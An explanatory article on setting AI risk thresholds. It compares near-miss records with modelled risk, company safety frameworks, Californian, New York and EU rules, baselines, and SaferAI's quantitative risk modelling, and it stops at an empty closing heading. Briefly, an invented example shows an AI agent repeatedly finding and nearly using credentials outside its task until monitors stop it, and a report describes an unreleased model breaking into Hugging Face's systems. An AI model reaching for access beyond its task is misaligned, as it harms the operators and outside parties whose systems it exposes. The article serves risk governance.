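# Setting AI risk thresholds from recorded near-misses and from modelled risk

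## What a risk threshold is and what evidence can set it

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how much risk people will accept from a technology. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants write such limits as the highest acceptable probability of an accident of a given severity in a given period. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the lawmakers who oversee them, similarly have to decide when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release without further safeguards. For evidence, analysts can build a risk model, which is a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a size of harm. They can also keep a record of what AI systems have done, including incidents that nearly led to harm.

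The risk model and the record of near-misses can disagree. In an example with invented figures, a developer must decide whether to release a new AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer's analysts have simulated 10,000 possible years after release. The agent does no serious damage in 9,700 of them, causes a loss of $100 million in 260, and causes a loss of $5 billion in 40. The developer's limit is a 1% chance per year of a loss of $1 billion or more. The simulated chance is 0.4%, so the release passes.

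But the company also kept a log during six months of internal use. Eleven times the agent found credentials to systems outside its task, and each time an engineer or an automatic monitor ended the session before the agent used them. The analysts had assumed two such events in that period. If every path to a billion-dollar loss starts with such an event, and the rest of the simulation is unchanged, the chance of that loss is closer to 2.2% and the release fails the threshold. However, the safeguards worked all eleven times, so the analysts may have been too pessimistic about them.

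The eleven events are near-misses. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set by its operator. A near-miss is a recorded event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. This definition is close to the official US one that appears in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If the agent had used the credentials even once, the log would contain an incident, whether or not anyone lost money.

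### Writing the limit down

In its general form a risk threshold is

P(harm ≥ S in time T) ≤ p

where S is a severity (in deaths, say, or dollars), T a period, and p the highest probability that whoever sets the threshold will accept. For the developer above, S is $1 billion, T is one year and p is 1%. Risk analysts call the left-hand side an exceedance probability.

A threshold needs all of these quantities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one framework that describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk. Without p, no estimate could show that a model was over the limit. American aviation guidance includes all the quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites its limit of one in a billion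 per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The choice of period also matters. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year at exactly that limit has about a 1% chance of such a failure each year. A yearly limit on an AI model, by contrast, stays the same however many people use the model, so analysts have to include the amount of use in their estimate.

A limit on exceedance also differs from a limit on expected harm, which is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. In the simulation the expected harm is $22.6 million a year, of which $20 million comes from the 40 worst years. Those years are the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, very large outcomes. A technology that cost $22.6 million every year would have the same expected harm but no chance of a billion-dollar loss. However, an exceedance limit does not reflect how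 far losses go past $1 billion. If the 40 worst years cost $500 billion each instead of $5 billion, the chance of passing $1 billion would still be 0.4%, but the expected harm would rise to about $2 billion a year.

### Risk above a baseline

People could attempt biological attacks before language models existed, and a developer cannot bring that risk to zero by withholding a model. For risks of this sort a limit often applies only to what the model adds. The baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the model, the marginal risk is the addition, and the threshold becomes

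P(harm ≥ S in time T, with the model) − P(harm ≥ S in time T, without it) ≤ d

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use a 0.01% increase in the risk of a bioweapon attack as an example, and they treat marginal risk as an absolute difference. If the baseline risk were 1% a year (an invented figure), a model could raise it to 1.01% under this limit. If the limit were read as a relative increase, the model could raise the risk only to 1.0001%, which is a hundred times stricter.

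An estimate of the risk a model adds depends on the baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the baseline is a world in which attackers do not use language models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose parameters anyone can download, compares a release with existing tools and proprietary models, so a release that only copies cheap and accessible abilities adds very little risk. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

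A moving baseline lets small increases in risk add up. If a marginal threshold allows each model to add 0.01 percentage points to the risk left by its predecessor, ten successive models can all pass and together raise the risk by 0.1 points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Fixing the baseline at a date or adding a limit on total risk can avoid it. Even with these remedies, comparing risk on the day a downloadable model is released does not establish how much harm people may later do with it.

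Some risks have no baseline to subtract. The danger from an agent that escapes its operator's control would not exist without the agent, so in the release decision above, the marginal risk equals the total risk.

### Capability thresholds and tiers

Most AI developers use capability thresholds rather than a number of this kind to make decisions. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers further safeguards, and it stands in for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Some practitioners count the safeguards as part of the threshold, which can cause confusion when companies compare thresholds.

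Frameworks often set ordered levels, called risk tiers, with names such as High and Critical, and require different safeguards at each. A single risk threshold creates two tiers, acceptable and unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that an organisation can stack several thresholds to create finer rules, such as a middle tier in which the risk is acceptable only if the developer has reduced it as far as possible or notified particular people. The British nuclear regulator uses two thresholds in this way, treating a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

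Most AI frameworks move a model from one tier to the next based on its capabilities rather than the probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is an input to a risk model and should not be mistaken for its output. The same model can be less dangerous behind a monitored service than as a free download. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well the likely targets defend themselves, and testing the model measures neither.

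### Deciding by capability, with risk behind it

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use both kinds of threshold, in a fixed order:

1. Define risk thresholds.
2. Use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds.

The middle step is the least familiar, so here is an example. Suppose that one group a year makes a serious attempt at a biological attack, with a 0.1% chance of success without help from AI. Under the limit of 0.01 percentage points a year, the model may raise that chance to at most 0.11%. The developer looks for the level of ability that would produce this rise, perhaps a certain score that novices reach on a laboratory-planning task with the model's help, and makes that score its capability threshold. At each later release, its staff test for the score instead of estimating the probability of an attack again.

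But if five groups a year make an attempt, the margin for each shrinks to 0.002 points, so the score has to be lower. Testing the model can't show how many groups there are. A developer has to estimate that number if it derives its capability threshold from a risk threshold instead of picking it by intuition.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in basing decisions directly on a risk threshold. The public cares about harm, and a capability is only a step towards it. A common limit also lets a company allocate its safety effort consistently, since a given chance of a thousand deaths is equally bad whether the cause is a pathogen or a failed power grid. If managers set the limit before they see any results, they have less room to talk themselves into a release. A limit on risk also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a company need not commit early to a measure that later proves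 useless.

Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, which Koessler and colleagues consider the main objection to risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives three reasons: there is little historical data, AI systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and the interactions between technology and society are hard to model. A limit of one in 10,000 is of little help if competent analysts' estimates of the same risk range from one in 100 to one in a million.

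Somebody also has to choose the number, which means weighing possible deaths against the benefits of the technology. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to do that. There is a problem of incentives as well, because a company that must stay under a number has a motive to produce a low estimate. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report that the 166 experts who took part generally shared this worry. Participants thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and that reliable methods of estimation were lacking. They agreed that thresholds need a justification but reached no consensus on what a good one would be. (The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool in the first place, and some participants raised that doubt unprompted.)

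The unreliability of risk estimates is a strong reason not to decide each release by a risk figure, but a weaker reason to do without the estimates. A developer that relies on capability thresholds still needs some view of how a capability leads to harm, or it cannot explain why it set a threshold at one score rather than another. The uncertainty has moved to the second step, where outsiders may find it harder to see. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers have more trouble justifying and calibrating safeguards once these lose their connection to concrete accident scenarios. The three-step arrangement does give analysts time to work on the estimate between releases and have other people check it, instead of producing it in the last weeks before a launch. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improve.

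### What a risk model and a record can each supply

| Evidence | What it offers | What it lacks | In the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled risk | It can cover events that have not happened, including very large ones | It rests on assumptions, and exact figures can hide how weak they are | A 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year |
| Recorded incidents and near-misses | People observed the events | It is short and partial, and it concerns past systems | Eleven near-misses where the analysts had assumed two |

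The case for modelling is clearest for the worst outcomes, because a threshold for AI-assisted pandemics would be useless if it could be set only after several had happened. Yet, as Touzet and colleagues say, quantitative methods are only as valid as their assumptions, and people tend to give numbers too much weight when they look precise. The developer's 0.4% looks precise, but it depends on an assumed rate of two events in six months. If that rate is wrong, simulating a million years instead of 10,000 would give a steadier figure but not a more accurate one.

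Touzet and colleagues give phishing as another example. An attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access, and learns from the first hundred failures. Analysts who treat each attempt as an independent trial ignore this learning and so underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

The events in a record don't rest on that sort of assumption, but they are few, and which ones are included depends on what people notice and report. Ziosi and colleagues point out that historical data are sparse or absent for some risks, especially improbable and severe ones. They add that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and are not compatible enough to combine easily. A company's own log holds only what its monitors and engineers noticed, so a better monitor can raise the count even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The developer's eleven events also came from use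 by its own staff. Members of the public will give the agent other tasks, and a few will try to make it misbehave.

In practice analysts mix the two sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draws heavily on historical rates and incident reports for its baselines, and Koessler and colleagues count near-miss data among the inputs to a risk estimate. The developer can do the same. It has good reason, from its log, to drop the assumed rate of two events in six months. The log is weaker evidence about the safeguards, since safeguards that failed one time in ten would still have about a 31% chance of succeeding eleven times in a row. The log contains no evidence about the $5 billion, because no session got far enough to show what the agent would have done with the credentials.

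## What existing safety frameworks and laws base their thresholds on

The thresholds that AI companies publish mostly use neither simulated probabilities nor logs of near-misses, both of which the developer in the invented example had. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies, and nine of those policies contain capability thresholds. METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Companies choose the capabilities using threat models, which describe how someone could use a model's abilities to cause large-scale harm. A threat model is similar to a risk model but doesn't include frequencies or probabilities.

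The wording of a threshold determines what evidence could show that a model has crossed it. A threshold can be based on an ability, an outcome that the company has modelled, a comparison with an earlier date, or something that has already happened. The four best-known policies combine these in different ways.

### Threshold wording at four companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the plainest example of a threshold based on a model's abilities. In version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the lower of two weapons thresholds was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The higher was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Testers can look for the lower ability without estimating how many people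 would attempt an attack, by comparing the work of novices who have access to the model with that of novices who don't. METR describes trials of this sort that Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, they mark the point where a model without safeguards may pose "heightened risk of severe harm". The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to such harm and identifies the minimum abilities each path requires. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is closer to a modelled outcome. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Applying this wording literally would require a tester to estimate the number of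 attackers and their chance of success, but the threshold includes no figure to compare the estimate with.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and describes threat scenarios that could produce them. A model reaches the highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot reduce the risk. Meta treats a model's abilities as evidence that a scenario has become feasible. For the corporate network takeover, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces Meta's example of such evidence, a model that solves complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

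OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It bases its thresholds on what a model can do, often compared with a baseline from a particular year. A model reaches the High tier for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The Critical tier for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be new generations of models arriving, for several months, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024. Unusually, the company could confirm this sign only from a record of what had already happened, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator.

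OpenAI began rewriting its framework in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but was still assigning models to the existing tiers in November.

### Why OpenAI's Critical tier has little history to draw on

OpenAI separates its two capability tiers, High and Critical, by whether the danger has a precedent. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to harm. Critical capabilities could open up "a qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm that no past event closely resembles. In biology, a model is High if it helps novices make a known pathogen and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

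The distinction affects how useful historical data can be. For a High capability, analysts can start from the past frequency of a harm and estimate how much the model would change it. Suppose records showed two attempted serious biological attacks per decade, each with a 1% chance of success. These invented figures give 0.002 successful attacks a year. If tests and expert judgement suggested that a model would double the number of attempts and triple the chance of success, the estimate would rise sixfold to 0.012 a year.

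This method does not work for a Critical capability, because the past frequency is zero and multiplying zero by six still gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the probability from the steps an attacker or an AI system would need to complete. In a footnote, OpenAI describes past deployment as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

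Historical data can inform parts of a Critical risk model even if no past event resembles the whole scenario. For example, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes an AI model that finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and writes working attacks on them, without human help. Human specialists already find such flaws, so there is evidence about how long the work takes them and how quickly software makers release fixes. There is much less evidence about a single system that does all of this cheaply and many times over.

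OpenAI first assigned a model to the Critical tier in 2026. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, citing internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

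During those weeks, OpenAI could have cited a serious incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra took no part in that breach, so the incident was only indirect evidence about Astra. OpenAI said it based the classification on what Astra could do in tests.

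Successful authorised work also produces records of what a model can do. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, as Critical, up from High for its predecessor. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are strong evidence of ability, but they are neither incidents nor near-misses, and they do not show how often criminals would obtain such a model or succeed with it.

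OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models in its High tier, and during development as well for models in its Critical tier. The 2025 framework did not yet specify what the Critical safeguards would have to achieve, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had done so.

### Severity figures in company policies and law

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

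The American state laws set even lower casualty thresholds. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set its thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, but the amended version uses California's figures. For comparison, the British government classes an event as catastrophic in its National Risk Register if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage.

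The $5 billion loss in the simulation described earlier would be five times California's figure, provided it were property damage from one incident, but far below OpenAI's. A developer that planned only around OpenAI's definition could overlook events that Californian law treats as catastrophic. OpenAI does have other safeguards for lesser harms, and it chose a high bar to make sure that the worst risks receive enough attention. Because large losses are rarer than small ones, analysts can expect to find more past events near $1 billion than near $200 billion, so a threshold at the higher severity depends more on modelling.

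SB 53 sets the severity of harm but lets each company set its own capability thresholds. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law's words "foreseeable and material" serve some of the purpose of a probability in the formula P(harm ≥ S in time T) ≤ p, but a court would have to interpret them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vague threshold makes a violation harder to prove. If a company promises more safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful" help, it can argue about what "meaningful" means after the tests are finished.

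Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to model each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from such models) and to estimate its probability and severity, in words or numbers. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum probability that applies to all signatories.

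METR quotes the Code's rules for risk tiers. Companies must define the tiers by a model's capabilities (what it can do), and may also use risk estimates or the model's propensities (what it tends to do). The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches its top tier would therefore need to define another. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no cybersecurity tier above Critical, the tier Astra is now in.

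OpenAI addresses the Californian and European rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is among the three categories for which the company's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds. When OpenAI published the new document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

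### Fixed and moving baselines

Words such as "additional" and "uniquely" in these thresholds require a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to choose one. A company can fix the baseline at a date, such as 2023, or it can compare its model with what is already possible at the time of release. Under the second approach, the baseline moves each time anyone releases a more dangerous model.

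The small increases that a moving baseline permits add up faster if each allowance is a share of the current risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a severe attack was 1% a year in 2023, and that every company may release a model that raises the current risk by up to a tenth. Each release uses the whole allowance.

| Releases since 2023 | Total risk per year | Added by the latest release |
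|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 4 | 1.46% | 0.13 points |
| 8 | 2.14% | 0.19 points |
| 12 | 3.14% | 0.29 points |

All twelve models pass, and the total risk more than triples. The allowance also grows, so the twelfth company is allowed to add almost three times as much risk as the first. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". If the baseline were fixed at 2023, the limit would stay at 1.10%. The first release would reach that limit, and the second company would have to add safeguards or wait.

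A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If attackers became more skilled without help from AI and the risk rose to 1.2%, even a model that added no risk would be over the limit. The Frontier Model Forum raises this objection and warns that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. The careful company would lose business without making anyone much safer, since an attacker could use a competitor's model.

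Anthropic and OpenAI have both combined fixed baselines with allowances for what competitors do. When Anthropic assessed a model before adding safeguards, it compared the model with a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI measures novices' abilities in biology against a baseline of 2021 tools, but it can lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

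The last condition stops two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other's safeguards, but a third company without the rule can still set the minimum for both. If the third company's safeguards block only half of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 60% still meets the condition. The limit on overall risk is better protection, but it depends on the word "meaningfully", which has no numerical definition.

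Under one provision of Google's policy, a lack of recorded harm can justify loosening security. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Google may adjust the security around a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is reasonable if many people have used those models for years and someone would have noticed serious harm, but a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety when a model was released a few months ago or the source of a harm is hard to trace.

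### The missing probabilities

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies states a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and none publishes probabilities for the individual scenarios in its threat models. Meta scores highest on defining a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

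The policies also set no numerical limits for safeguards, such as the researchers' example of requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's refusals succeed. If attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year, ten succeed at a rate of 1% and fifty at 5%, so the missing figure could change a risk estimate fivefold. Ten of the twelve companies also make little or no commitment to track conditions outside the model, such as attackers' skills or the falling cost of misuse. As the earlier example of biological attacks showed, the right capability threshold can change with the number of attackers even if the model stays the same.

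The scores cover only written commitments, so they leave out any internal estimates a company has not published and do not show whether it keeps its promises. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and disclose that SaferAI helped to write one of the policies. These limitations hardly affect the finding about probabilities, since a reader can check whether a document states a probability.

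Nuclear engineers often work from past failure rates of components, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. AI developers who have numerical estimates at all often take them from expert opinion, partly because there is little historical data. The shortage of data also makes capability thresholds more appealing, because a company can test a model today without waiting for accidents to accumulate.

### Are capability triggers enough?

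Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider this arrangement unsafe. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), they argue that the companies treat any danger missing from their policies as small enough to ignore. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, but it represents only its authors' views. They reviewed earlier versions of several policies, including OpenAI's from December 2023.

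Collman and colleagues mainly argue that a list of foreseeable dangers does not amount to an estimate of total risk. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the minimum abilities that a path to severe harm requires, but Collman and colleagues reply that several different sets of abilities might each be sufficient. Someone might be able to engineer a pathogen with the help of a model that has detailed knowledge of biology, or one that is generally good at learning new skills or at planning and delegating. A company that tests only for the first could miss the others. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving persuasion out of its commitments because it was not well enough understood. In their view, this did not justify the omission, though an estimate that the risk was below some stated percentage could have.

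They object, too, that companies treat a passed test as proof that a model lacks an ability. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that the tests miss one crossing in five but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed the threshold anyway is

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

The figures are invented, but the calculation shows what a company leaves out when it reports only that a model is below the threshold. A 2.2% chance of error may be acceptable for some abilities and far too high for others. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish these error rates, along with the total risk they expect, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept once those safeguards are in place.

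The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework addresses part of this criticism. OpenAI now treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and it requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. It still does not state how much of that risk it would accept.

The best defence of capability triggers is that companies can use them now. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as "if-then" rules: if a model reaches a certain ability, then the company must take certain measures. Such a rule can cover a harm that has never happened, and it can work even when experts disagree about probabilities. For example, within days of the new test results for Astra, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical tier and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did not first have to prove that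 Astra was dangerous or agree on the annual probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, which could have taken much longer.

This defence works well for deciding to add safeguards, but much less well for deciding that they are sufficient. Someone eventually has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards barely specify the level of assurance required, which leaves the company committed to little. Even a rough probability would help at this stage, since outsiders could compare it with the test results and challenge it. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the first published numbers, and see that as a large part of the reason to publish them.

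In September 2026 OpenAI moved some way towards this position. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before certain large training runs continue. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company describes this as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

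A capability trigger also cannot cover an ability that nobody thought to list, but a broader measure might. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared industry thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Since perplexity reflects general ability, such a threshold could stop a model whose dangers no one had foreseen. However, a perplexity score has no direct connection to any particular harm, so companies would still need a risk model or an agreed precaution to justify their choice of score.

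### Comparison of the main texts

| Text | What the threshold rests on | Baseline | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Capability, chosen with threat models | 2021 tools for biology, 2024 pace for self-improvement; safeguards may change if a competitor's are weaker | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
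| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Capability | 2023; safeguards may change if a competitor's are weaker | In words only | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Capability, with expected harm in the weapons threshold | A world without generative AI, for weapons | In words only | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Modelled outcome, with capabilities as evidence | Existing tools, including other companies' models | In words only | None |
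| California, SB 53 | Capability thresholds that the company defines | Left largely to the company | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Left largely to the company | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers, with risk estimates as an optional addition | Left largely to the company | The company must estimate it | The company must estimate it, but there is no common limit |

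## Setting a threshold from a modelled distribution of harm

Company policies leave out the probability of harm partly because estimating it takes so much work. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the ways a plant could fail, estimate the probability of each step towards failure and combine the results. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adapts this approach to AI in six steps, ending with an estimate of yearly harm. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the six steps to cyberattacks.

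### Six steps from scenarios to an estimate

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI's examples allow 560 combinations. Analysts discard the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that have been common in the past or that language models are likely to make easier. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios. This method might omit unfamiliar attacks, such as an AI agent spreading a new kind of worm among self-driving cars. The methodology paper describes this as acceptable because the analysis covers only the next 12 months.

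In the second step, analysts break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The product of these four is the expected harm per year. Here is an example with invented figures, for criminal groups that lock the files of small firms and demand a ransom:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 |
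| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $180 million |

The chance of success is the product of three probabilities. Without AI, a group has a 40% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, then a 25% chance of extracting a payment. With AI, the first two rise to 50% and 60%. No row above the last grows by more than 60%, but the expected harm grows by a factor of 3.6. A company that tested each ability separately could easily miss the size of the overall increase.

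It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match to a test of the model. But an analyst who lists the ways into a network will leave some out, while an expert who estimates the overall chance of getting in may allow for them without thinking about it. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so their combined estimates may not correspond to any single attack.

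Analysts use historical data mainly in the third step, when they estimate the baseline risk from past attacks and a specialist reviews the numbers. SaferAI tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data, so it is weak evidence of how well reviewers would do in biology.

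Analysts can't tell from past attacks what a new AI model would add, so in the fourth step they choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the missing evidence. SaferAI considered incident reports but found them too scarce and too closely tied to older models, so it chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the scenario, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks.

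The fifth step connects the benchmark to the risk through expert elicitation. Specialists look at a task and imagine a model that can solve it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write a certain kind of malware. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They discuss their answers and then estimate again. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so analysts can later use any new model's score to look up its risk. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

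The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the expected harm. Taking all the values in a run from one expert preserves the connections between them, since someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect the same for others.

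The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. A limit of the form P(harm ≥ S in time T) ≤ p needs a distribution that includes this yearly variation. Suppose every expert agrees that an attack costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. Every draw then gives an average harm of $1 billion a year. Someone who read the output as a forecast would see no chance of a loss above $50 billion, when the chance is 1%. The methodology paper mentions, but does not use, a remedy in which a second simulation inside the first generates chance events for each set of values. It also recommends modelling the most extreme outcomes separately.

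### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of their nine scenarios. The estimates were much higher still for a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used, Cybench and BountyBench. All four quantities contributed to the increase. The models did not consistently give more help to either novices or skilled attackers, so a threshold based only on novices would miss part of the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that other specialists could identify the ones they dispute.

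The human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Its nine cybersecurity specialists disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The panel's estimates were therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold has to identify.

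Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play the experts for all nine scenarios. The methodology paper describes five simulated experts, including a specialist paid to break into large companies' systems. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but expected AI to cause smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were lower and their ranges narrower, and the gap between their estimates and the human ones widened as the tasks became harder.

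Low estimates with narrow ranges are the more dangerous kind of error for a threshold, because they would let through a model that the human panel would have stopped. But nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts' lower estimates are reasonable in one respect, because Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and a model that solves them all may still do poorly against a real company. SaferAI also found that the simulated estimates barely changed when it swapped one benchmark for the other, but this consistency doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

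There is some evidence for using language models in this way. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites research in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. But there is no known answer against which to check an estimate of the chance that a model will help a criminal through one step of an attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records concern about the lack of validation and strong interest in testing the method. It also leaves open whether skilled human forecasters can estimate such probabilities.

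### A dollar limit for cyberattacks

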